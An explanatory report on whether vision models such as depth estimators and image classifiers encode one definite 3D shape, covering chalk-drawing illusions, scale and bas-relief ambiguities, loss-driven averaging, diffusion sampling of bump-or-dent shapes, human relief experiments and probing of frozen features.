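# Whether vision models represent definite three-dimensional structure behind their right and wrong outputs

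## What would it mean for a vision model to represent one definite 3D shape?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and outputs something about it, such as the name of the main object or a distance for every pixel. The image is flat, but the scene it shows usually has depth. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), a study of how such models encode the direction of view, calls it a basic question whether a model builds an internal description of the 3D scene or only learns regularities of the 2D image. Whether the model's answers are right or wrong does not settle this, because a model can name an object or estimate a distance correctly without representing any particular shape, and it can be wrong while representing a specific one.

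Suppose an artist draws a pit in chalk on a level pavement. From where the photographer stands, the drawing looks like a square hole with a floor and a back wall. A depth model, which outputs a distance for each pixel, gives distances that fit a hole. An image classifier, which outputs a category, gives "manhole cover" (one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*). The two mistakes may have different causes, although they look alike. A manhole cover is a flat disc, so the classifier's label does not imply a hole.

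*The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) collects real photographs of this kind, including chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on a flat surface. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups paintings on walls and floors with printed pictures, video screens, holograms and mirrors. The real surface under the picture, here the pavement, is the carrier surface. A depth model is right about the chalk pit when the distances it predicts match those to the carrier surface. "Pit" is a good reading of what the artist drew and is wrong only as a description of the pavement.

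### What the models compute

A depth model outputs a depth map. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a grid D, the size of the image, in which D(u, v) is the distance from the camera to the surface seen at pixel (u, v). Some models output metric depth, in metres. Others output relative depth, which leaves the scale and sometimes an added constant undetermined, so if D is a valid answer, αD + β is also valid for any positive α. Many models work with inverse depth, 1/D, which is proportional to disparity, the shift of a point between two side-by-side views. A related quantity is the surface normal, the direction a surface faces at a point. The normal of a pavement points straight up, and the normal of a pit's back wall points towards the viewer.

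Classifiers and depth models are often built on the same architecture, the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for image recognition. It cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side. At that size, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels yields 4,096 patches. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has a self-attention step, which mixes information from all the patches into each vector, and a small network that transforms each vector separately. The vectors after a given layer are the model's activations, or features, at that layer. Nothing in this design supplies a third dimension. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the network must learn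 even the two-dimensional arrangement of the patches from data.

Classifiers and depth models differ in their final part. A classifier carries one extra vector through the layers alongside the patches, and a final step converts that vector into a score for each category. A depth model has to produce a value for every pixel. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's current model, in which a component called the decoder takes the patch vectors from four layers, spaced six apart in the 24-layer version, and merges them into a map of inverse depth. Information about shape could therefore enter the features early and either reach the output or get lost on the way.

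To find out what the features contain, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that takes the features as input and outputs a property such as depth or surface normals. They keep the features frozen by leaving the model's own weights unchanged. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. If retraining the whole model on depth gives good results, the model may have already encoded depth, or its weights may only have been a good starting point for learning it. Probing frozen features rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't show whether the model itself relies on what the probe finds.

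### One specific shape

Philosophers call a general property a determinable and its more specific versions determinates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* traces this use of the terms to W. E. Johnson's *Logic* of 1921. Red is a determinate of colour, and scarlet is a determinate of red. Anything scarlet is red, but something can be red without being scarlet. Determinates at the same level also exclude each other, so nothing is red and blue all over at once. For shape, "has some depth here" is a determinable. "Square pit, half a metre deep, with vertical walls" is one of its determinates, and it rules out a round pit or a pit one metre deep.

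A red dress must be some particular shade of red, but a person can represent it as red without representing the shade. Nanay, in *Perceiving Indeterminately*, bases an account of human perception on this difference, and Munton, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, likewise argues that vision routinely picks up general properties without the more specific ones. Similarly, a vision model's features might represent a pit as hollow without representing its depth, even though every real pit has one depth.

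The format of an output can hide whether the features behind it determine a definite shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* recounts an example from Daniel Dennett: people who picture a tiger in their minds usually cannot say how many stripes it has, whereas a painted or photographed tiger has a definite number. Dennett concluded that mental images are not really pictures. Critics answered that some pictures leave details open too. A stick figure need not show whether the woman it depicts wears a watch, and Jerry Fodor suggested that a blurred photograph may have no definite stripe count. Every cell of a depth map must hold a number, so the map is complete even if the features behind it determine no shape at all. The description "manhole", by contrast, leaves width, depth and wall angle open even if the features determine all of them.

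A probe that outputs a depth map must fill every cell, just as the depth model itself must, so one complete map is poor evidence of a definite shape, however detailed it is. Agreement between readings that could have disagreed would be better evidence. The readings might come from a depth probe and a surface-normal probe that researchers train separately, or from two views of the same place. In this report, a model has definite structure for an image when its features fix one specific 3D shape for the visible surface, up to a stated ambiguity, and different ways of reading the model agree on that shape. The ambiguity needs stating because one photograph always fits more than one scene. For example, a small pit close by can look identical to a large one farther off. El Banani and colleagues likewise require "3D aware" features to encode the visible surface and stay consistent across views.

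A network doesn't need an internal depth map to represent one definite 3D shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the analogy of a box with a picture of a rabbit on its front. A slide projector inside the box could produce the picture, and so could a computer that stores only zeros and ones. The computer's data would still specify where the rabbit's ears are.

### The pavement and the pit in numbers

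It helps to see how much a specific shape implies. Put the camera 1.5 metres above the pavement, point it horizontally, and give it a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The ray through a pixel v rows below the image centre drops v/1000 metres for every metre forward, so it meets the pavement at a forward distance of D = 1500/v metres. Let the drawing run from row 500, which is 3 metres away, up to row 300, which is 5 metres away. Now replace the drawing with a real pit that has the same outline and is half a metre deep. Its floor lies 2 metres below the camera, and a ray reaches it at 2000/v metres unless the back wall, 5 metres away, gets in the way first. Down the middle of the drawing the two shapes give these depths:

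| Rows below image centre | Flat pavement | Pit half a metre deep |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (near edge) | 3.00 m | 4.00 m, floor |
| 450 | 3.33 m | 4.44 m, floor |
| 400 | 3.75 m | 5.00 m, foot of the back wall |
| 350 | 4.29 m | 5.00 m, back wall |
| 300 (far edge) | 5.00 m | 5.00 m, top of the back wall |

For the pavement, 1/D = v/1500, so inverse depth changes linearly across the image, as it does for a plane at any tilt. Yao and colleagues use this property to correct the disparity of a painted region by fitting a plane to the bare surface around it. The pit breaks the linear pattern at its near edge, where depth jumps by a metre because the rim hides the nearest metre of floor, and at row 400, where the surface turns from horizontal to vertical.

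### What can lie behind an output

At least five different states of the features could stand behind the model's answer about the chalk drawing, and they predict different things.

- Correct shape: the features fix a level pavement with chalk on it. A depth probe should give the pavement column of the table, and a normal probe should give "up" over the whole drawing.
- One coherent wrong shape: the features fix a pit. The depth probe should give the pit column, and the normal probe should give "up" on the apparent floor and "towards the camera" on the apparent wall, with the change at row 400. A wrong output that follows from such a shape is a coherent error.
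- Correct geometry that the output misses: probes find a level pavement, yet the depth map shows a hole or the label is "manhole". This is an output failure. In a depth model the fault would lie in the later layers or the decoder. In a classifier, the dark outline might drive the label while the level surface in the same features has no effect on it.
- Several shapes held as alternatives: the features carry both the pavement and the pit, perhaps with different weights. A small change to the photograph, such as a shoe resting on the drawing, might then switch the whole region from one column of the table to the other.
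- Cues that add up to no single shape: the features register that a patch is dark, that some lines converge and that one area is higher in the image than another, and each of these shifts the estimated depth by itself. The depth probe might give a hollow while the normal probe still gives "up" everywhere, or the wall might sit behind a far edge that it ought to meet.

A model whose features represent only "hollow", with no particular depth, also belongs with the last state, though it takes care to distinguish it from a model that holds a set of alternatives. Philosophers dispute a similar distinction in human perception. On one view, a person who sees a dress at dusk assigns probabilities to specific colours, such as scarlet and crimson. Nanay holds that the person represents a less specific colour, first reddish, then red, and finally scarlet as the light grows. Nanay allows that some shades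 may still seem likelier than others, which brings the two views close together. In the pavement example, the two kinds of representation can be distinguished. At row 400, a model that holds exactly two alternatives has only 3.75 metres and 5 metres as candidates, while a model that holds only "somewhat hollow" has a whole range.

### Why a right answer proves little

Even if the depth model had output a perfectly flat pavement, it might not represent a 3D shape. In the formula D = 1500/v, distance depends only on the image row v, so a network could reproduce the whole pavement correctly by learning the usual distance for each row of a photograph taken at chest height. Height in the image is an image cue, a 2D regularity that correlates with depth, and it is the only cue a model needs when the ground and camera are level.

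The output can also completely hide alternatives that the features carry. Suppose six in ten of the training scenes that look like this photograph are flat and four in ten are real pits, and the features carry both possibilities. A network that minimises squared error does best by outputting the mean. At row 400 that is 0.6 × 3.75 + 0.4 × 5.00 = 4.25 metres, which matches neither shape. A network that minimises absolute error does best by outputting the median, which is 3.75 metres, the same as for flat pavement. Liu and colleagues list both errors as standard training objectives, and Hu and colleagues use absolute error in inverse depth as one of four terms in theirs. The same mixed features can therefore produce either an intermediate depth or a completely flat pavement, depending on which error the developers trained the network to minimise.

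A coherent but wrong shape can also produce right answers if the question is coarse. The pit and the pavement share a far edge at 5 metres, and the near edge is closer in both, so a model that represents a pit will always be right when asked only which edge is closer. A model can also represent the correct geometry and give the right answer without using that geometry. For example, a classifier's features may represent the surface of a real manhole cover as level, while the classifier identifies the cover only from the pattern cast into the iron.

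### Why systematic errors are more useful

If a model represents a specific but false shape, its errors depend on one another, whereas errors scattered at random from pixel to pixel reveal little beyond noise. For example, if the depth map puts row 450 at 4.44 metres and the surface there is level, the floor of the pit is half a metre down. With the back wall at 5 metres, the foot of that wall must then appear at row 400, and the normals must change at the same row. One wrong number, the depth of the pit, determines a whole column of wrong distances, so an investigator who has read part of the column can predict the rest.

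The usual scores do not capture this pattern. Nguyen and colleagues object that average per-pixel error cannot distinguish a slight, uniform miscalibration from a large invented obstacle. A map with a hollow that is wrong by one metre over a tenth of the image, and correct elsewhere, has the same mean absolute error as a map that is wrong by ten centimetres everywhere, though only the hollow has edges and walls to check.

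However, an error can be systematic without reflecting a coherent scene. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) attributes human depth illusions to strategies that generally work but fail under certain conditions. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie between lines that converge like railway tracks, and people see the bars as unequal. People make this error reliably, but it could come either from representing a complete scene, with a track bed running into the distance, or from a rule that enlarges whatever lies near the point where lines meet.

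The chalk pit raises the same doubt. If the model's features treat dark areas as distant, the model will place the dark back wall far away in every photograph, just as it would in a real pit. The artist can test this by redrawing the wall in pale chalk and keeping every outline in place. A pit can have a pale wall, so a model that represents the pit should still put the wall at 5 metres, while a model that relies on darkness should place it closer.

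Cropping the photograph is a less precise test. Nguyen and colleagues count it as a failure when a model's depth estimate for a region changes once the surroundings are removed, because the pavement itself has not changed. This is a fair test of accuracy but a weaker test of definite structure, because the crop also removes evidence, such as the kerb and the bare paving around the drawing. A model could fail it while representing one definite shape for each image, a pavement for the full photograph and a pit for the crop.

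## How much of a shape can a single image settle?

A photograph records how much light reached the camera along each line of sight, but not how far the light travelled. Any pixel of the chalk drawing could therefore show a surface at any distance, if the surface had the right colour there. Only assumptions about the camera, the lighting or the paint narrow the choice. Under each set of assumptions, some group of 3D scenes, called the image's ambiguity class, still produces exactly the same image.

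### Size, distance and focal length

In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of the camera appears x = fX/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, an object one metre wide at 10 metres covers 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 pixels, and so does an object two metres wide at 20 metres (1,000 × 2/20). If every X and Z in a scene grows by the same factor, the factor cancels and the image does not change. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, describe this as the possibility that a scene is a miniature replica of a larger one. They add that the ambiguity can affect a single object, such as a drone in the sky that could be large and far away or small and close.

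A pit half a metre deep, seen from a camera 1.5 metres up, looks the same as a pit twice the size seen from 3 metres up. Unless the camera's height is known, the image shows only that the pit is a third as deep as the camera is high. But scaling does not change surface normals, so an investigator can compare a normal probe with a depth probe without knowing the scale.

An unknown focal length also makes the shape ambiguous. Doubling f and every Z while keeping the widths the same leaves x unchanged, but turns a cube into a box twice as deep as it is wide. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes a related trade-off for faces, in which a change of distance compensates for a change of focal length. A depth map alone therefore does not specify a 3D shape. As Wu and colleagues point out, it gives the distance at each pixel but not the sideways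 position, which depends on the focal length.

### Aligning a depth map before scoring it

The constant shift that many depth models leave undetermined comes from their training data. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) combined several collections of images, including 3D films. For some stereo footage nobody knows the distance between the two cameras, and post-processing has moved the pictures sideways, so the disparities are valid only up to a scale and a shift. The training objective ignored both. To score such a model, an evaluator first finds the numbers s and t that minimise

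Σ (sDᵢ + t − D*ᵢ)²

where Dᵢ is the model's value at pixel i and D*ᵢ is the true value. The best s is the covariance of D and D* divided by the variance of D, and t then makes the two averages equal.

The covariance can be negative, and then the fit reverses near and far. Suppose a wall is 500 centimetres away with a bump that comes 10 centimetres closer, and a model outputs a dent 10 centimetres deep in the same place. The true values are 490 on the bump and 500 elsewhere, and the model's values are 510 and 500. With s = −1 and t = 1,000 the fit is perfect, so the dent would be scored as a correct bump. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* defines its scale as positive. *Visibility-Aware Reference Generation for Benchmarking Visual 3D Reconstruction in Vegetation-Rich Environments* (2026) requires s to be at least 0.000001, though it does so to keep its log-scale error finite. Under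 either rule, the best fit flattens the dent by moving s towards 0, and the output then scores about as well as a flat wall.

It also matters whether D stands for depth or for inverse depth. Adding a constant to the inverse depth of the level pavement tilts the pavement but keeps it flat, because 1/D still changes linearly from row to row. Adding a metre to its depth bends it. The points at rows 500, 400 and 300 move to 4, 4.75 and 6 metres away and 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 metres below the camera, so they no longer lie on a straight line. *Repurposing Diffusion-Based Image Generators for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), which introduced the depth model Marigold, therefore aligns depth outputs with true depth and disparity outputs with true inverse depth. In *SpatialArena*, a benchmark of 52 current models, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that aligning one disparity model's outputs with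 true depth instead of true inverse depth nearly tripled its relative error, although its predictions had not changed.

Alignment can also remove errors that people notice. Wu and colleagues distorted the true depth maps of 95 synthetic scenes and asked people whether each map was correct for its image. People were sensitive to stretches and shifts of depth or disparity, but stretching or shifting disparity does not change a score that aligns disparity first. A good score after alignment therefore shows only that the model's map belongs to a certain family of shapes, some of which may look plainly wrong.

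### Relief, light and paint

Shading seems to reveal how deep a surface is, but sculptors have long known how to cheat. A bas-relief is a carving only a few centimetres deep that looks fully rounded from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille (1999), in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, proved that the same uncertainty applies to any matte object under distant light, when the lines of sight are parallel. Let h(x, y) be the distance from the image plane to the surface. Each surface of the form

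h′ = ah + bx + cy

can produce the same image as the original, given suitable changes to the light and to the surface's reflectance (the share of light it sends back). The factor a stretches or flattens the relief, while b and c tilt it.

In the proof, n = (p, q, −1) is the direction of the surface normal where the surface has slopes p and q in the two image directions. A matte surface with reflectance ρ, under a light with direction and strength s = (s₁, s₂, s₃), has brightness ρ(n·s)/|n|. The transformation changes the slopes to ap + b and aq + c, so the new normal is n′ = (ap + b, aq + c, −1). If the light also changes to s′ = (s₁/a, s₂/a, s₃ + (bs₁ + cs₂)/a), then n′·s′ = n·s at every point. The normal's length still changes from |n| to |n′|, but repainting the surface with reflectance ρ|n′|/|n| keeps the brightness the same. For example, if a sculptor halves the depth of a relief (a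 = ½, b = c = 0), the sideways part of the light must double. A patch that sloped at 45 degrees needs paint with 79% of its former reflectance, and a patch that faces the viewer needs no new paint.

Belhumeur and colleagues show that the shadows also match when a is positive, and that the result holds for any number of distant lights. No algorithm or biological visual system can tell the surfaces apart from such images without knowing something about the shape, the paint or the light. In practice, the repainting hardly matters for moderate changes in shape. The researchers rendered human heads with the depth multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and the paint unchanged, and the frontal images were too similar to reveal the difference. When the depth is reduced tenfold, the shading does reveal the flattening.

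Setting a = −1 turns every bump into a dent. The slopes change sign but |n| stays the same, so the surface needs no repainting, and the sideways part of the light reverses. A dent lit from above has the same shading as a bump lit from below. Belhumeur and colleagues caution that cast shadows may differ greatly between the two, which gives a viewer one way to tell them apart. Small curved patches can have even more possible shapes. *From Shading to Local Shape* (2013) shows that four quadratic patches (one convex, one concave and two saddles), each with its own light, can produce the same image.

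| What can vary | Under which assumptions | What the image still settles |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Pinhole camera | Angles, normals and ratios of lengths |
| Stretch along the line of sight | Focal length unknown | Which surfaces are flat, and which of two points is nearer |
| Depth and tilt of the relief | Matte surface, distant light, parallel lines of sight, light and paint unknown | Which surfaces are flat, and bump or dent |
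| Bump or dent | The same, with no cast shadows | Where the surface curves, but not which way |
| Everything along each ray | Any paint allowed | Nothing about depth |

The last row is the chalk drawing case. Wu and colleagues give the example of a castle and a printed photograph of it, which may be impossible to distinguish in a single image.

### Two scenes, one output

If a castle and a printed photograph of it give identical images, a deterministic model produces identical activations at every layer and identical outputs for both, so no probe can tell the two scenes apart. Any depth map the model outputs must be wrong for at least one of them. By itself, that error shows only which scene the model's training favoured, not how the model works.

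A claim of definite structure must therefore leave open all the shapes that would give the same image, and which shapes those are depends on what else the features specify. If the features specify a matte surface but not the light, shading supports at most agreement on "a dent of some depth, or a bump under the opposite light". Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2000), in *Directing the mental eye in pictorial perception*, apply the same standard to human observers. They count a perceived scene as correct if it would give the same image, even when it is not the scene in front of the camera.

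Wu and colleagues consider human perception a reasonable reference for scoring models in cases like the Ames room, a trapezoidal room that looks rectangular from one particular spot. If developers trained a model to output the trapezoid for that view, they argue, it would also output trapezoids for real rectangular rooms. That may be right for a general-purpose depth model, but the question about the carrier surface is a different one and has to be answered using the true distances.

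### What training does with two candidates

Suppose a patch of shading fits a bump of +10 centimetres and a dent of −10 centimetres equally often in the training data, and the network has no other clue. If it outputs a height of h, the expected squared error is ½(10 − h)² + ½(−10 − h)². The error is smallest, at 100, when h is the mean, 0, which is a flat surface that never occurred in the data. An output of 10 would give an error of 200, because it would be off by 20 centimetres half the time. If bumps make up 70% of the cases, the minimum is at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 centimetres, which is also a height that no surface in the data had.

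However, a 4-centimetre bump is the 10-centimetre bump flattened to 0.4 of its depth, so the two belong to the same bas-relief class. An investigator who allows for bas-relief would accept the 4-centimetre bump as valid and could not tell from the map that it is an average.

Averaging the pavement and the pit gives a shape just as plausible as either. With the previous section's odds of six in ten for the pavement, the mean depth on the floor of the pit is 0.6 × 1500/v + 0.4 × 2000/v = 1700/v. That is a level surface 1.7 metres below the camera, or a basin 20 centimetres deep. Behind it, the averaged surface climbs those 20 centimetres over a distance of 75 centimetres, instead of rising vertically like the wall of the pit. This basin matches neither the pavement nor the pit, yet its parts fit together. Averaging therefore doesn't always leave visible errors, and a tidy depth map cannot rule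 it out.

Current models more often minimise absolute error. *ZipDepth* (2026), a model for small devices, combines this with a term that compares changes in depth across the image. Minimising absolute error favours the median, which here is the full 10-centimetre bump, with its 70% probability, rather than the 4-centimetre one. The median can still produce a scene that never occurred, because it is taken at each pixel separately. If three scenes are equally likely and each has bumps at a different two of three places, every place has a bump in two of the three scenes, so the pixel-by-pixel median has all three bumps. The term for changes in depth links neighbouring pixels, which complicates this calculation, but the model can still give only one answer.

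### Drawing samples instead

A diffusion model can give different answers to the same image because it starts from random noise, which it removes in steps guided by the image. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, used this to recover both the bump and the dent. Their small network, about 10 megabytes, outputs surface normals for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained it on about 8,000 computer-generated images of 400 everyday objects, all matte, lit from random directions and without cast shadows. They also added flipped copies of patches from the interior of objects, so that each of these patches appeared as both convex and concave.

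A patch by itself can come out either way, so something must join the patches into one surface. Han and colleagues did this during the denoising, with three kinds of correction:

- Within a patch, the normals must belong to a real surface. If p and q are the slopes in the x and y directions, p must change with y exactly as q changes with x. Otherwise, a walk around a small loop would end at a different height from where it began.
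- Across the seam between two patches, the surface should continue to curve at the same rate.
- The light should come from roughly the same side everywhere. The program estimates the light direction that best explains each patch, sorts the estimates into two groups, and flips the patches in the smaller group. It then adds some noise and resumes, to repair the seams.

The program repeats the process at several resolutions, from fine to coarse and back. Han and colleagues removed these components one at a time. When the program treated patches independently, local shading cues did not produce a coherent shape, because neighbouring patches got different shapes and their normals were inconsistent. Enforcing consistency at one resolution made the surface smoother but left broken seams. Using several resolutions improved the seams, but each bump could still flip independently, so four bumps allowed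 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Adding the lighting correction reduced the results to two main ones, with the whole surface either one way round or the other.

For the main test, they designed images that people can see as either convex or concave. They drew 100 samples from their model for each of four of them, and did the same with Wonder3D, a larger model built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They then used the Wasserstein distance to compare each set of samples with an even split between the two correct shapes. This distance measures how far the samples would have to move to match that split, so lower is better.

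| Model | Four circles | Nested rings | Star | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder3D | 30.94 | 38.96 | 27.78 | 27.90 |
| Patch model, no flipped copies in training | 33.79 | 39.56 | 22.04 | 23.02 |
| Patch model, full training | 12.59 | 29.96 | 17.32 | 18.27 |

The full model covered both shapes in every case. Wonder3D's samples covered only one or lay close to a flat plane, so a model that can sample will not necessarily produce the alternatives. Without the flipped copies (middle row), the patch model did slightly worse than Wonder3D on the circles and rings, probably because the training objects included many convex, rounded shapes. Some of the balance between bump and dent therefore came from the researchers' choice of training data, although even the model without flipped copies produced both shapes for some images.

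The models that gave only one answer differed in which one they gave. For two of the designed surfaces, Wonder3D and Marigold, which also builds on Stable Diffusion, tended to output hollows, while Depth Anything, a deterministic depth model trained on 62 million images, output bumps. The same split appeared for an image of cobble-like bumps lit from below. Each answer fits the shading under some direction of light, so the difference cannot be explained by one model misinterpreting the shading. Han and colleagues attribute the hollows to a built-in bias toward light from above. In a separate experiment, they showed that training can create such a bias. Their own model favoured the hollow interpretation of a test image when 80% of the training images were lit from above, but not when the light directions were evenly distributed. On two satellite photographs of craters on Mars, their model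 produced both craters and mountains, while Wonder3D, Marigold and Depth Anything each produced only one of the two.

The number of alternatives the model produced also depended on its training data. On exactly quadratic patches, where theory allows four shapes, samples from the model trained on everyday objects did not cluster around those four. They did after the model was retrained on random smooth surfaces, which contain many more such patches. A model's samples therefore show the alternatives that training made likely, and can omit some that the image allows.

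Han and colleagues worked with matte, untextured surfaces, and note that highlights, cast shadows and repeated textures remove many of these ambiguities. On seven photographed objects from an existing collection, the patch model was about as accurate as earlier methods, but its score averaged the best five of 50 samples, a selection that would be impossible with a single depth map from a deterministic model.

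*Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) extends the idea to pairs of images. It tests a generative stereo model, which outputs object boundaries as well as disparity, on scenes where either of two overlapping regions could be in front. Local evidence cannot settle the order, and people sometimes see it switch as they look. Different samples from the model can show both orders, though they do not always. A model that gives one answer per pixel would have to output one of the two boundary maps or an invalid average of them. So even a second view of the scene may leave a choice between whole shapes.

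### How people settle the question

People looking at a photograph face the same ambiguities, and experiments on pictorial relief, the depth people see in a picture, show how they resolve them. In *Ambiguity and the 'mental eye' in pictorial relief*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2001) used four tasks to measure the relief that four observers saw in four pictures. The reported shapes often differed greatly between observers, and between tasks for the same observer. These differences almost disappeared once the researchers factored out the transformations of shape that are consistent with the picture.

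Koenderink, van Doorn and Wagemans (2015), in *Deploying the Mental Eye*, give the details of one such comparison. Three observers looked with one eye at a photograph of a sculpture. For each of 53 lines across the figure, they arranged a row of beads on the screen to match the depth profile they saw. Together the lines covered 157 points, enough to reconstruct a surface. Each observer did this six times, three times with one imagined viewpoint and three times with another. To compare two surfaces, the researchers fitted

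z′ = A + Bx + Cy + Dz

which is the bas-relief formula with an added constant. In one comparison between two observers with different viewpoints, the raw depths had practically nothing in common: one set explained about 0% of the variation in the other. After the fit it explained 86%. For one observer's own two viewpoints, the figure rose from 28% to 83%.

Four adjustable numbers cannot produce such a match across 157 unrelated points. But the tilt terms could account for much of the match if one of the surfaces were mostly a slope, so the percentages overstate how much of the finer relief the observers shared. The three observers were the researchers themselves, who had years of practice at such tasks. *Reference Frames and 3-D Shape Perception of Pictured Objects* supports the general pattern. In that study, allowing for tilt as well as depth scaling usually explained significantly more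 of the difference between two reliefs than scaling alone.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding of Wu and colleagues that people notice stretched depth maps, because the tasks were different. They showed people the candidate geometry without its texture, under new lighting and with contours drawn on it, so that distortions would stand out. Koenderink and colleagues asked people what they saw in an ordinary photograph. *The many facets of shape* (Todd and Petrov, 2022) illustrates the same contrast with a sheared model of a human head, which looks normal from the front and obviously distorted from the side.

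The regression can compare two depth readings from a vision model that look unrelated. A depth probe and the model's own output might correlate poorly and still describe the same relief, with one a stretched and tilted version of the other. The comparison is useful only if a single set of values for A, B, C and D fits the whole surface, because almost any two smooth maps would match if each small region had its own values. Koenderink and colleagues suspect that people sometimes change the transformation from one part of a picture to another. An observer who did this could report a convincing shape for every part without having one shape for the whole.

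## What 3D information can be read out of models trained on other tasks?

A model trained to name objects or generate pictures never outputs a distance, so its answers don't show whether its features encode depth. Researchers test this by training a probe to predict distances from the features. If the probe is accurate on photographs it has not seen, the features must carry some information about depth.

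### How researchers train a depth probe

To train the probe, researchers first need photographs with measured depth. Most use NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with a Microsoft Kinect, which measures distance as well as colour. They run each photograph through the frozen model and keep the patch vectors from one or more layers. The probe learns to predict the measured depth from these vectors, and the researchers then score it on separate test photographs.

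*Growing to See* (2026), a study of how to train vision transformers more efficiently, describes a typical probe, trained on 24,230 images and tested on 653. At each pixel, the probe computes 256 numbers, each a weighted sum of the features there. It sets negative numbers to zero, adds 0.1 to every number and divides each by the total, so that the results add up to one. The predicted depth is the average, weighted by these results, of 256 distances evenly spaced from one millimetre to ten metres. The score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count more.

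Like a depth model, this probe can hide alternatives because it outputs a mean. Inspecting the 256 weights would not reliably reveal them, because training corrects only the mean, and many different sets of weights give the same mean.

### How powerful should the probe be?

The simplest probes are linear. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) uses one with 769 adjustable numbers, a weight for each of a patch's 768 features plus a constant. It reads each patch separately, so it cannot compare one patch with another. If it recovers how far away a patch is, the network must already have brought the necessary information from the rest of the image into that patch's vector. The main argument for linear probes is that they are too simple to compute much geometry themselves. But linear probes vary widely in size. The 256-value readout, applied to the same 768 features, would have about 197,000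 adjustable numbers.

El Banani and colleagues object that a linear probe may miss depth information that a model does encode. They argue that a model that recognises categories should keep them linearly separable, but it need not encode 3D properties linearly or in a single layer. Their own probe resembles the decoder of a depth model, taking features from several layers, combining neighbouring positions and outputting a dense map.

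Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, found a case where a linear probe misses information that a small two-layer network can read out. The task was to decide whether a given shadow belongs to a given object, with yes and no answers equally common. On the features of two strong models, the linear probe did little better than guessing, while the two-layer network reached about 84%.

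A more powerful probe can compute more of the depth itself instead of reading it from the features, and it needs more training data. Sanghavi also trained a two-layer network with 197,000 adjustable numbers, and its best average error on test images was 92 centimetres, against 87.5 for the linear probe. A two-layer network can closely imitate a linear probe, so its worse score most likely means that it overfitted the 675 training images. Sanghavi concludes that depth occupies a simple linear part of the features, but the result shows only that much of the recoverable depth is linear, and a larger probe with enough data might find more.

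### Comparing models by what they learned to do

The usual starting point for this research is El Banani and colleagues' comparison of 26 trained models covering ten training methods. They used the NYUv2 dataset for rooms and NAVI for single objects. On NAVI, probes trained to predict metric depth learned only each object's average distance, so the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 at its nearest point to 1 at its farthest. They also trained a second set of probes to predict surface normals.

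The table gives their results for eight of the models. For depth, it shows the percentage of pixels where the larger of the predicted and true values is less than 1.25 times the smaller. For normals, it shows the percentage of pixels where the predicted normal is within 11.25 degrees of the true direction.

| Model | What it learned to do | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Normals, rooms | Normals, objects |
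|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match features across views of one image, without labels | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 47.6 |
| DeiT III | Classify images | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generate images from text | 82.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| MiDaS | Estimate relative depth | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| SAM | Outline objects | 75.6 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 36.7 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 | 30.3 |
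| SigLIP | Match images with captions | 63.8 | 36.5 | 30.7 | 21.5 |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 | 17.0 |

DINOv2 ranks first in every column, although its training objective doesn't involve depth. During training, a "student" network learns to reproduce the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from another crop of the same image, or from patches hidden from the student. El Banani and colleagues call the success of such models surprising, since it is unclear why this objective would encourage them to represent depth.

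DeiT III, a classifier, scores four points higher than Stable Diffusion on depth in rooms but almost 19 points lower on surface normals. Features that fixed one definite shape should support both readouts, but DeiT III's features support a fair depth map and rather poor normals. A larger DeiT III reached 55.7% on room normals, so this is not a fixed limit of classification. Across all the models, depth and normal scores have correlations above 0.82, though El Banani and colleagues found that within a single image the two readouts mostly err in different places.

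CLIP's probe produced blurred depth maps that seemed to follow rules of thumb such as "floor pixels are close". The maps looked plausible for rooms but clearly wrong for objects, which appear in many poses and offer fewer such rules. Training on captions doesn't by itself prevent a model from encoding depth. A convolutional version of CLIP, ConvNeXt, scored 78% on room depth, while a transformer trained on the same captioned images scored 52%.

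MiDaS is a depth model, yet it scores below a classifier in rooms. One possible reason is that MiDaS learned from data whose scale and shift were unknown, while the room probe has to predict depth in metres. The gap nearly disappears on the rescaled objects. The probe also uses only the features of MiDaS's main network, not the depth map that MiDaS outputs.

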